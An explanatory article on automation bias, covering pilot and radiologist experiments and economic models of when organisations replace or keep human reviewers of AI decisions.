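# Automation bias and the replacement of human judgement by AI systems

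## What automation bias is, and what counts as replacing human judgement

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts the output. Psychologists documented it among pilots in the 1990s. It now matters in practice to hospitals, employers, insurers and software companies, which let artificial intelligence (AI) systems make or propose decisions and often keep a person to check them. A checker who accepts nearly everything the system produces adds little, and an organisation that notices this has a reason to stop paying for the check.

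The bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An omission error means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when someone posts a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the spelling checker did not underline it. A commission error means acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when a driver follows the navigation system past a "road closed" sign. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, traced both errors to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a rule of thumb). *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) applies the idea to AI and extends it to organisations, which can over-rely on a system just as individuals can.

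### The flight-simulation experiments

In 1992 Mosier, Palmer and Degani put pilots through a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, report that 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine with the automated checklist, compared with 25% with a traditional one.

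*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a cleaner comparison, an experiment with 80 undergraduates on a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving target aligned while they watched a map and four gauges, and they had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Each student faced 100 of these events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid was imperfect and that the map and gauges were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six events and a wrong prompt for six others.

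| Events | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 71.85 correct | 83.03 correct |
| 6 on which the aid gave no prompt | 0.18 missed | 2.44 missed |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong prompt | no prompt to follow | 3.92 wrong prompts followed |
| All 100 | 83.68 correct | 88.67 correct |

The students with the aid missed about 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for the students without it. (Skitka's discussion reports the aided students' accuracy on these six events as 65%, but her mean works out to 59%.) Only one aided student followed none of the six wrong prompts, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

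Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), covering what appears to be the same experiment after its publication in a journal, treated the disparity as a cause for alarm about modern cockpits. The totals are less alarming, because the students did better overall with the aid than without it. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the events the aid got right and about six fewer on the twelve it got wrong. This comparison treats every event as equally important, and the advantage would disappear if mistakes on those twelve were about 1.8 times as serious as mistakes elsewhere.

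Comparing the students with a machine acting alone bears more directly on replacement. A machine that carried out every prompt would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, and the students who supervised the prompts managed 88.67. They corrected five or six of the aid's twelve failures but got wrong about five events that the aid had got right. Skitka remarks that people performed at almost exactly the automation's level of reliability. The students had only two short practice sessions and nothing at stake, so the result is weak evidence about trained staff, but it shows that people can correct some of a machine's errors and still add almost nothing to the number of events handled correctly.

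In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found no significant difference in either kind of error between those working alone and those working in pairs. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each prompt had no effect, and neither did telling participants that they must verify. Training that explained omission and commission errors cut the number of wrong prompts followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not change omission errors. Professional experience does not reliably protect people either. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in the 1998 study of pilots, those with more experience were more prone to omission errors.

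These experiments all tested conventional automation, using prompts and checklists in which the experimenters had planted faults. They did not test AI systems that can write a fluent justification for their advice, which may make wrong advice harder to resist than a wrong prompt on a screen.

### Why people make poor monitors

Almost a decade before the cockpit studies, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the trouble lay in the job that automation leaves to people. She wrote mainly about the control rooms of industrial plants. She observed that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible, and the operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

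People are bad at monitoring systems that rarely go wrong. Bainbridge cites vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The company installed the computer because it decides faster than the operator and weighs more factors, so even an attentive operator cannot check its decisions as they are made and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called monitoring such a system "an impossible task".

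Taking over goes badly because skills fade without practice, and an experienced operator who has spent his time monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. This loss of ability is called deskilling. It matters most when an operator has to take over, because something has already gone wrong and the process needs more skill than usual. He also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process. Bainbridge added that the first generation of monitors relied on skills learned by doing the work manually, which later generations could not be expected to have. The most successful automated systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because they give people the least practice.

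Her paper is an argument supported by other people's studies, and some of it is specific to control rooms. A clerk checking an AI's decision on an insurance claim, for example, does not have to stabilise a chemical process within minutes. The point about monitoring carries over more easily, since someone checking an accurate AI also goes through long stretches in which nothing is wrong. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited the argument through case studies and concluded that the ironies persist even though the technology has become faster and more reliable. It relied on published or reported cases, so it could not establish how widespread the ironies are. NASA lecture slides on automation claim that the more a system automates, the more it helps when it works and the more problems it causes when it fails.

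### Bias, complacency and justified reliance

Jovchevski and colleagues apply the term "automation bias" only when someone accepts a wrong recommendation despite having contradicting evidence available. For example, a pilot shows automation bias by following a faulty navigation instruction despite a visible discrepancy on the instruments. The researchers would also exclude errors that come from an unreasonable workload. In an organisation, a reviewer's errors may look like automation bias when they are caused by a staffing plan that allows only ten seconds for each case.

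A high approval rate therefore proves very little. Suppose a reviewer approves 98 of every 100 decisions that an AI proposes. If the AI is right 98 times in 100, the reviewer may have corrected both of its errors, or may have missed both and overturned two correct decisions. To tell which, we need to know the catch rate (the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects) and the number of false overrides (correct decisions that the reviewer changes to wrong ones). Jovchevski and colleagues describe research on a psychological source of false overrides called "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm err then reject its advice even though it outperforms human judgement.

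Complacency is closely related to automation bias, but it usually means watching a machine too little, whereas automation bias concerns what a person decides based on the machine's output. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Complacency and automation bias overlap, since a person who has stopped watching will commit omission errors. But divided attention cannot be the whole cause of automation bias, because a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, also found it in single tasks, such as interpreting computer-read electrocardiograms.

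### A mental shortcut or too much trust

Researchers have offered two main explanations for automation bias. One is that people rely on an automated cue to save the mental effort of checking for themselves. The other is that they trust the machine more than its reliability warrants, because of its reputation or because it has worked well for them before.

Skitka used written scenarios to test whether people made commission errors in the simulator because they did not look at the gauges or because they looked and then discounted them. She asked 200 students to imagine themselves in an aircraft, a car or a nuclear power station where the computer and the gauges disagreed, and told them exactly how reliable each source was. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04, so the students had no general preference for the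 computer when both sources were in front of them. Skitka concluded that the errors in the simulator came from failing to look at the gauges, and probably not from discounting them.

This favours the shortcut account, with two reservations. The questionnaire supplied the gauge readings, which removed the effort that people are avoiding according to that account. In the car and power-station scenarios, the students also leaned towards whichever source called for action. The simulator's wrong prompts generally called for action too, so some commission errors may reflect a preference for acting over doing nothing.

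The evidence on trust is mixed. Students in the simulator thought the aid was about 81% reliable in announcing events, when it was 94% reliable, and they still missed events it failed to announce. But those who believed that the aid made them more accurate, or that it relieved them of responsibility, made more errors of both kinds.

Jovchevski and colleagues keep both explanations but apply them to different behaviour. In weak automation bias, the person never consults the contrary evidence, while in strong automation bias, the person knows of it and defers to the machine anyway. Their examples include the American Patriot missile batteries that fired on two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. The operators had noticed that some of the system's displays were wrong but still acted on its threat classification. Putting the contrary evidence on the reviewer's screen should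 therefore help against the weak form but may do little against the strong one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. It highlights a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, which fits the shortcut account, and when they viewed AI more favourably, which fits the trust account, so both mechanisms probably operate. The report adds that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the outcome. Researchers also have little access to data on how people use these systems in practice, and few studies follow users over long periods.

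### From a person deciding to nobody deciding

Organisations seldom go from a human decision to a machine decision in one move. The usual possibilities lie along a scale.

| Step | What the AI does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Nothing | Decides every case |
| Assistance | Advises | Decides every case |
| Review of every case | Proposes a decision | Approves or changes it before it takes effect |
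| Review of escalated cases | Decides most cases and passes on the rest | Decides only the cases passed on |
| Audit of samples | Decides every case | Examines some decisions afterwards |
| Full replacement | Decides every case | Makes no routine check |

Replacement means that the AI's decision takes effect without any person deciding that case. By this definition, replacement starts when an organisation reviews only escalated cases, because no person decides the others. That is well before the bottom of the table.

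When a person moves from working with an AI's assistance to reviewing its output, they still handle every case, but they now start from a finished answer. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey found that bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the analysis. If a reviewer approves everything without reading it, the AI is in effect making the decisions, whatever the organisation chart or the law says.

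Escalation changes which errors a person can catch. Suppose a retailer receives 1,000 refund requests a day, and its AI passes 100 to staff and decides the other 900. If 1% of those decisions are wrong, nine customers a day get a wrong answer that no employee has seen. Staff see only the cases the system marks as doubtful, so they never see the errors it makes with high confidence. This is an omission error built into the workflow, and a more diligent reviewer cannot correct it.

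An audit can find such errors, though slowly. If the retailer checked a random 2% of the 900 daily decisions, it would review 18 a day and find a wrong one roughly every five or six days. Over several months, that would give a usable estimate of the error rate, but it would do very little for the individual customers, whose refunds the AI would already have refused or paid.

None of these steps has to remove a job. A job includes many tasks, and a system may take over the judgement while a person still handles exceptions, speaks to customers, keeps the system running and signs the record. Bainbridge expected people to remain in automated plants, partly because some tasks cost more to automate than the product justifies and partly because the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human in them. She wrote that the remaining job can be very boring and very responsible, with no chance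 to acquire or keep the abilities that the responsibility demands. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators switched the process back to manual.

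## When an AI system becomes cheaper than a person

An AI system can make more mistakes than a person and still cost an organisation less. This happens when the money it saves across all its decisions exceeds the cost of the extra mistakes, setup and maintenance.

### The cost of one decision

A person who makes decisions costs an organisation their wages plus the losses from the decisions they get wrong. Call the wage cost of one decision *w*, the person's error rate *p* and the cost of an error *E*. On average a decision then costs *w* + *pE*. An AI system likewise has a running cost *r* and an error rate *q*. It also has a fixed cost *F*, which the organisation pays every year however many decisions the system makes, for work such as connecting it to the organisation's records, testing it and repairing it. With *N* decisions a year, each AI decision costs *r* + *qE* + *F*/*N*, so the AI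 is cheaper when

*N* × [(*w* − *r*) − (*q* − *p*)*E*] > *F*

The bracket contains the running saving on each decision minus the cost of the AI's extra errors.

Suppose a person costs $6 a decision and errs in 4% of cases, while an AI costs $0.20 and errs in 5%. An error costs $100, and the AI's fixed cost is $300,000 a year. An organisation that makes 100,000 decisions a year would face these costs:

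| Cost per decision | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages or running cost | $6.00 | $0.20 |
| Expected cost of errors | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| Share of fixed cost | none | $3.00 |
| Total | $10.00 | $8.20 |

The AI saves $180,000 a year, although it makes 1,000 more mistakes than the person would. Each decision costs $4.80 less with the AI, before its fixed costs of $300,000 a year, so the AI is cheaper overall above 62,500 decisions a year ($300,000 ÷ $4.80).

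Whether the AI is cheaper also depends on what an error costs. At 100,000 decisions a year, the AI costs $2.80 less per decision before errors, but it makes one extra error in every 100 decisions. It is therefore more expensive than a person if an error costs more than $280. This limit is higher for a larger organisation, which divides the fixed cost among more decisions, but it never exceeds $580. Above that, the extra errors cost more than the whole difference between the wage and the running cost per decision.

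The higher the stakes, the stronger the case for using whichever makes fewer mistakes, the person or the AI, so people shouldn't necessarily keep every high-stakes decision. If the AI erred in 3% of cases instead of 5%, more expensive errors would strengthen the case for replacing the person.

The average cost of an error can also differ. A person's mistakes tend to be scattered, while a fault in an AI system may repeat in every similar case until somebody notices. If the AI's errors cost $140 on average and the person's still cost $100, the AI's total rises to $10.20 and its advantage disappears. The organisation saves the $6 only if it pays for fewer hours of work, and some companies that cut customer-service staff later had to rehire. It could also keep a person to review the AI's decisions, which would add a cost and bring a benefit that depends on how many errors the reviewer corrects.

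### Errors that other people pay for

An organisation often suffers only part of the harm its mistakes cause. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim may lose nothing if the customer doesn't appeal, and an employer seldom learns that it has rejected a good applicant.

Suppose an error in the example costs $400 in total, of which the organisation bears $100 and its customers bear $300. The organisation's own costs do not change, so at 100,000 decisions a year it still replaces the person and saves $180,000. But the 1,000 additional errors cost its customers $300,000. Counting everyone's losses, a decision costs $22.00 with the person and $23.20 with the AI, so replacement leaves the organisation and its customers together $120,000 a year worse off.

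The organisation also replaces people too early as the technology improves. At this volume, it gains from switching once the AI's error rate falls below 6.8%, but switching lowers the total cost to everyone affected only when the rate is below 4.7%. If the error rate fell by half a percentage point a year, the organisation would switch about four years too early. It also switches at too low a volume, at 62,500 decisions a year, when the total cost favours the AI only above about 166,700.

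This holds because the AI in the example errs more often than the person. If it erred in only 2% of cases, the organisation would undervalue the improvement and replace people too late. It would switch at about 38,500 decisions a year, although switching would benefit everyone taken together once the volume reached about 21,700.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the checking of AI systems, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). In its model, a company that deploys AI pays the full cost of checking the output but bears only a fraction of the harm from unchecked output. Some of the benefit of checking also goes to other companies, which can use the resulting tools and safety knowledge. Both effects lead companies to check too little. In the model, a company spends more on checking when it faces more liability or deploys more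 AI, and less when the AI already follows people's intentions well.

Catalini and colleagues therefore favour strict liability and compulsory insurance, among other measures. If the organisation in the example were liable for the full $400, it would keep its staff until it reached about 166,700 decisions a year. The rule would have to cover human errors too. If the organisation paid $400 for each AI error and only $100 for each human one, it would not switch at any volume, even if the AI made slightly fewer mistakes than its staff.

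### Why the last gains in accuracy cost the most

In the example, the AI's accuracy is fixed, but an organisation can often pay to improve it. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have studied this choice for computer vision, meaning AI that interprets images.

*Beyond AI Exposure* by Svanberg and colleagues (2024) examined which visual tasks were worth automating, whereas most earlier research had considered only which tasks AI could perform. The researchers surveyed people who knew the tasks to find out how accurate a system would have to be, then compared the estimated cost of building that system with the wages it would save. In one example, a small bakery employs five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of ingredients. A camera system that took over the checking would save about $14,000 a year, much less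 than it would cost to develop and run. Across the American economy, the study found that the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for visual tasks.

That figure is now mainly of historical interest because it reflects the cost of building a specialised system for each task. Today a bakery could instead pay a small fee per image to use a general AI model that somebody else has trained.

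*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) considers an option that the first study left out, in which a firm automates part of a task and leaves the rest to its workers. The model measures each party's share of the work by how much uncertainty it removes. For example, picking the right label out of eight equally likely ones takes three yes-or-no questions. An AI that narrows the eight labels down to two does the work of two of those questions, which saves two-thirds of the labour. Full automation means the AI alone reaches the accuracy people normally achieve.

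To estimate the resources needed for a given level of accuracy, the researchers fine-tuned a vision model (trained an existing model further on a particular task) in 80 settings, varying the amount of data, the size of the model and the number of categories to distinguish, and fitted a curve to the results. For a task with two categories, the curve implies that a small system saves 80.4% of the labour and a medium-sized one saves 91.1%. The medium-sized system needs four times as much data, five times as many training steps and a model 20 times as large. Training computation is proportional to steps multiplied by model size, so saving about 11 percentage points more labour takes 100 times as much computation.

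Investment yields more at first on more complicated tasks, because there is more left to gain. With 500 categories, the same increase in resources raises the saving from 35.1% to 75.1%, which still leaves a quarter of the work to a person. In both cases, a firm should stop improving the system when the next improvement would cost more than the wages it saves.

Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They asked 3,778 people familiar with these occupations how often workers make mistakes, and used the AI model GPT-4o to estimate how complicated each task was, with researchers checking the answers. They then calculated how much of the pay for visual work would be worth automating:

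| Who shares one system | Worth automating | Of which full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in one occupation at one firm | 10.8% | 2.4% |
| The whole US economy | 99.6% | 95.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, partial automation is often the rational long-run outcome, "not merely a transitional phase". The estimates support this only when each firm has to build its own system. When everyone shares the cost of development, full automation is the better choice almost everywhere. Sharing the cost within a single industry group, a much less extreme assumption, already raises the total to 96.7%. In the industry groups that would choose partial automation at that scale, the systems do 93.4% of the visual work on average.

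Sharing a system spreads its fixed cost over more decisions. In the worked example, a firm with 10,000 decisions a year could never justify spending $300,000 on its own system. If seven such firms shared one, they would make 70,000 decisions a year, and the AI would be cheaper than a person for all of them. This assumes that the system works equally well at each firm without further adaptation. Li and colleagues treat the savings from sharing across the whole economy as an upper limit.

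Even that limit amounts to less than 4% of all US labour compensation, because most work isn't visual. The results vary widely between occupations. If firms in an industry shared a system, it could take over about 24% of airport security screeners' working time, nearly all of it through full automation, since screeners sort what they see into a handful of categories. Zoologists, who may have to tell more than 250 species apart, spend about 13% of their time on visual tasks. Automating those tasks would save less than half of that time, and a person would still have to take part in each one.

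The two studies have four authors in common, but the second puts the share worth automating at a single firm at less than half of the first study's 23%. The second study allows for partial automation, which should add tasks that firms would otherwise leave alone, so its lower figure probably comes from new estimates of how complicated the tasks are and how much accuracy costs. Because the estimates differ this much, an individual firm should not base its decision on them.

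The model also assumes that a person finishes the work the AI leaves, reaches the usual human accuracy and needs time only in proportion to the remaining uncertainty. Automation bias makes this doubtful. If the AI narrows eight labels to two and leaves out the right one, a worker who trusts the shortlist will quickly choose a wrong label. The model also takes current human accuracy as its target and leaves out the cost of individual errors, so a firm cannot use it to decide whether a task needs greater accuracy than its staff achieve now.

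### Cheap to automate, expensive to verify

Catalini and colleagues are more concerned with the cost of checking whether an AI was right than with the cost of making it accurate. Their model compares two costs for every task.

The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, and is higher for tasks that depend on many hard-to-measure factors. The cost to verify equals an expert's wage multiplied by the time until the outcome is known, divided by the expert's experience. A programmer finds out almost at once whether code compiles, while an investor in a new company may wait years to learn whether the decision was good. The formula includes the waiting time because someone remains responsible for the outcome throughout, even if the review took only an hour.

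A company automates a task when the AI costs less than the wage, and verifies the result when checking costs less than the company is willing to spend on it. This gives four combinations, for which the paper has its own names:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

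Catalini and colleagues' central claim is that the Runaway Risk Zone will grow, because companies can add computing power quickly but experienced people are scarce and take years to train. They share Bainbridge's concern that automation leaves newcomers without the practice they need to become experts, and add that experts' corrections become training data for the systems that replace them.

Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. This gap understates the danger when some of the tasks people can afford to check are ones AI can't do cheaply. Suppose that out of ten tasks, AI can do six cheaply and people can afford to check five, but only four tasks are in both groups. The gap is one task in ten, yet a company can automate two tasks that nobody can afford to check. If AI then becomes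 cheap enough for nine tasks and people can still afford to check only five, at least four tasks go unchecked. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the number of automated tasks that people can't afford to check drives the risk.

The model is theoretical, and the paper does not estimate either cost from data. In the main version wages are fixed, so checking becomes more expensive as experience declines. But in an extension, experts' wages rise faster than their experience, so more experienced checkers cost more. Whether a decline in expertise would make checking more expensive therefore depends on how wages respond, which would need to be measured.

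The most important assumption is that verification will remain human work. This is partly true by definition, because the paper counts any check a machine can carry out as execution rather than verification. One example is a unit test, a short program that tests whether a piece of code gives the right result. A company can't tell from this definition how much checking people will still have to do, and it could be very little if automated tests keep improving.

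The paper names areas where checking an answer is already much easier than producing it. For example, a mathematician can confirm a proof without knowing how the AI found it. Some business decisions are also easy to check, since a company can compare a refund with the original order or recalculate an invoice total. Hiring decisions are much harder to check because an employer rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed, and without that information neither a person nor a machine can tell whether the rejection was right. Slow or missing feedback is therefore a better guide to which decisions will remain hard to verify than whether a person or a machine is involved.

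Companies can also use one AI to check another. Catalini and colleagues consider this in an extension of their model, where the cost of verifying falls along with the cost of computing. They warn that it creates false confidence, because a checker with the same blind spots as the first system will approve the same mistakes. They represent this with a penalty for correlated errors, and they assume the penalty is large without estimating it.

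In the worked example, even a poor AI checker could be worth having. The first AI makes 5,000 errors in 100,000 decisions a year. A second system that costs $0.20 a decision, or $20,000 a year, pays for itself if it corrects 200 of those errors, or 4%, provided it adds no significant fixed costs and doesn't overturn correct decisions. The danger is that managers will overestimate the checker and remove other safeguards. If they believe it catches 80% of errors when it actually catches 10%, they will think that 1% of decisions are wrong when the true figure is 4.5%.

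Human checking can create the same false confidence. In the model, a task counts as verified once a company can afford to have a person check it, but Skitka's students added almost nothing to the accuracy of the automated prompts they supervised. Before a company assumes that only people can verify its AI, it should test human and AI checkers on the same cases, including some with planted errors, and measure how often each catches errors and how often each wrongly overrides correct output.

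### Whether a completed task is getting cheaper

AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to less than $0.50 in early 2026. But the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, and newer "reasoning" models often generate many more before they answer. If a model costs half as much per token but uses three times as many, the task becomes 50% more expensive.

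Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compiled 21,024 list prices and adjusted them for how well the models score on standard tests. The adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a wide uncertainty range of roughly 10% to 59%. All of the fall happened in 2025.

The prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year. Nearly all of the adjusted decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. An organisation that stays with the model it has tested therefore gets little of the benefit. If it switches, it needs to measure the error rate again, because a better average score on public tests does not guarantee fewer mistakes on its own cases.

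Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen. This is weak evidence that prices have stopped falling, because the study took the number of tokens each model needs from a single set of measurements in July or August 2026 and applied it to all earlier months. The data also covered only a small part of the market.

Other researchers instead track the cheapest model that can reach a fixed standard, and they also find rapid declines. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance on science and mathematics tests falls by a factor of five to ten each year, including the cost of the additional tokens. Zhu also cites a 2026 estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

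The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The faster rates of decline are more relevant to a company whose task stays the same and that can switch to the cheapest adequate model. A company that always buys one of the leading models may see no reduction in its bills. None of these studies measures a whole business process, including failed attempts and staff time spent on corrections, so it remains uncertain how quickly the full cost of a completed task is falling.

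For many routine decisions the answer would make little difference. Running costs are such a small part of the total in the worked example that even a tenfold fall barely changes the point at which replacement pays:

| Change in the worked example | AI becomes cheaper above |
|---|---|
| No change | 62,500 decisions a year |
| Running cost falls from $0.20 to $0.02 | about 60,200 |
| AI's error rate falls from 5% to 4% | about 51,700 |
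| Fixed cost falls from $300,000 to $150,000 | 31,250 |

The price of computing matters much more when an AI has to work through a long task. If computing cost $4 per decision, the AI would be cheaper than the person only above 300,000 decisions a year. At $0.40 per decision, that threshold would fall to about 65,200.

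## When a human reviewer improves the AI's decisions, and when not

A person who reviews an AI's decisions corrects some of its mistakes, but also takes time and sometimes changes a right answer to a wrong one. Review is worthwhile when the benefit of the corrections outweighs the reviewer's time and the harm from the new errors combined.

### How many errors a reviewer has to catch

The AI from the earlier cost example errs in 5% of cases, and each error costs $100. In 100 decisions it makes five errors, which cost $500. If each review costs $2, reviewing all 100 decisions costs $200, so review saves money only if the reviewer catches more than two of the five errors, or 40%. If the reviewer also overrides 1% of the correct decisions, that adds about one new error per 100 decisions, and the catch rate must exceed 59%.

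As before, *q* is the AI's error rate and *E* the cost of an error. Call the cost of a review *k*, the catch rate *c* and the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overrides *f*. If a false override costs as much as any other error, review pays when

*c* × *q* × *E* > *k* + *f* × (1 − *q*) × *E*

The catch rate this requires changes a great deal with the stakes and with the quality of the AI:

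| AI's error rate | Cost of an error | Catch rate needed, no false overrides | Catch rate needed, 1% false overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 | 40% | 59% |
| 5% | $1,000 | 4% | 23% |
| 2% | $100 | 100% | impossible |
| 2% | $1,000 | 10% | 59% |
| 1% | $1,000 | 20% | impossible |

When the stakes are higher, the reviewer's time matters less, but wrongly overriding a correct decision does more harm. If an AI errs in 5% of cases, a reviewer who overrides 1% of its correct decisions has to catch at least 19% of its errors to avoid increasing the total number of errors, however serious each error is. If the AI errs in only 1% of cases, the same reviewer adds almost as many errors as there are to catch.

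Skitka's students lost nearly all the benefit of correcting the aid's errors by overriding it when it was right. They got only 0.67 more events right per 100 than they would have by following the aid's prompts every time. If each review cost $2, an error would have to cost about $300 for their supervision to pay for itself.

Whether a human review is worth its cost also depends on whose losses count. If an error costs $400 in total and the organisation bears $100 of it, a reviewer who catches a quarter of the errors saves the organisation $1.25 per decision and everyone together $5. If the review costs $2 per decision, the organisation has a financial reason to cut it, even though it saves more overall than it costs.

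### Two opinions based on the same evidence

A reviewer's opinion is most useful when it rests on evidence the AI didn't use. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If one raises the alarm and the other's result is unknown, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If both raise it, and they relied on separate evidence, the chance is 83.1%.

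If both alarms come from the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second adds no information, and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who mistakes the agreement for independent confirmation will believe the chance is 83%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and experiments have found it in many settings, including finance.

Amin and colleagues build a model around it. The person and the AI each see some of the clues to an unknown quantity, such as the severity of an illness. The *overlap*, written λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The *precision* of a set of clues measures how much information it carries (technically, it is one divided by the variance). Write τ₀ for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H for the person's clues and τ_A for the AI's. The expected squared error is then

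- 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) for the person alone
- 1/(τ₀ + τ_A) for the AI alone
- 1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*² for a person who uses the AI and neglects the overlap, where *T* = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

In the last formula, 1/*T* is the error the person would make if the two sets of clues really were separate. The rest is the extra error from overlap, which arises partly because the AI adds less new information and partly because the person counts the shared clues twice.

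The automation threshold is the level of τ_A above which the AI alone gives the smallest error. Amin and colleagues find two cases. With low or moderate overlap the AI has to be better than the person before it should act alone, because up to that point the two do better together than either does separately. With high overlap, the AI should take over as soon as it matches the person, and the combination is never the best choice. If the person's clues and the background knowledge both have a precision of 1, the boundary between the cases lies at an overlap of 75%:

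| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | AI precision below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 67% | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 85% | below 1 | never | above 1 |

In the middle row, a weak AI makes the person worse. It contributes little that is new, and the person still gives it weight.

Amin and colleagues write that automation is "inevitable" as AI improves. This conclusion depends most on the assumption that people never learn. In the model, a person who allowed for the overlap correctly would always add something, so the AI alone would never be the better choice. The researchers acknowledge this, and say that training or a better interface would raise the threshold.

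The result also requires the AI to keep improving until it passes the threshold. In their account of overlap, the AI draws on a limited pool of accessible clues, which may exclude some of the person's clues, such as how a patient looks in the consulting room. If the whole pool had a precision of 1 in the example with 45% overlap, the AI could not reach the threshold of 1.55 even by using every clue in it, so automation would not be inevitable even if the person never learned.

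The model also compares only three arrangements, leaving out the option of giving some cases to the AI and others to a person. It sets the cost of the person's time at zero, which understates the case for automation. Nobody has yet measured the overlap in a real workplace, so an organisation can use the model to consider what its reviewers know that the AI does not, but cannot use it to calculate a threshold.

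### Experiments with professionals

The evidence for correlation neglect among experts comes mainly from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but on average its predictions did not improve their diagnoses, whereas the clinical history did. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain.

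The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of what they had seen. They also gave it too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. A team can therefore fail to benefit from a good AI even when no one defers to it. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and seldom to a radiologist with the AI's help.

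In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found much more deference. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
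|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is in effect the share of wrong ratings that each group caught, and the middle column implies that all three groups rejected nearly a fifth of the correct ratings. With 12 wrong ratings in 40, a hospital that accepted every rating would have been right 70% of the time. By the percentages in the table, the inexperienced radiologists would have been right about 62% of the time and the very experienced ones about 71%. The proportion of wrong ratings was artificially high, so these figures are weak evidence of how the same people would do with a working system in a screening programme.

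People can also make worse decisions when the AI helping them is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each assess 44 CVs with help from an AI, whose quality he varied between recruiters. Those with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. They spent less time and effort on each CV and were more likely to select the candidate the AI recommended. Recruiters with the worse AI stayed alert and got better at working with it. These effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, so experience did not protect them, though it had partly protected the radiologists.

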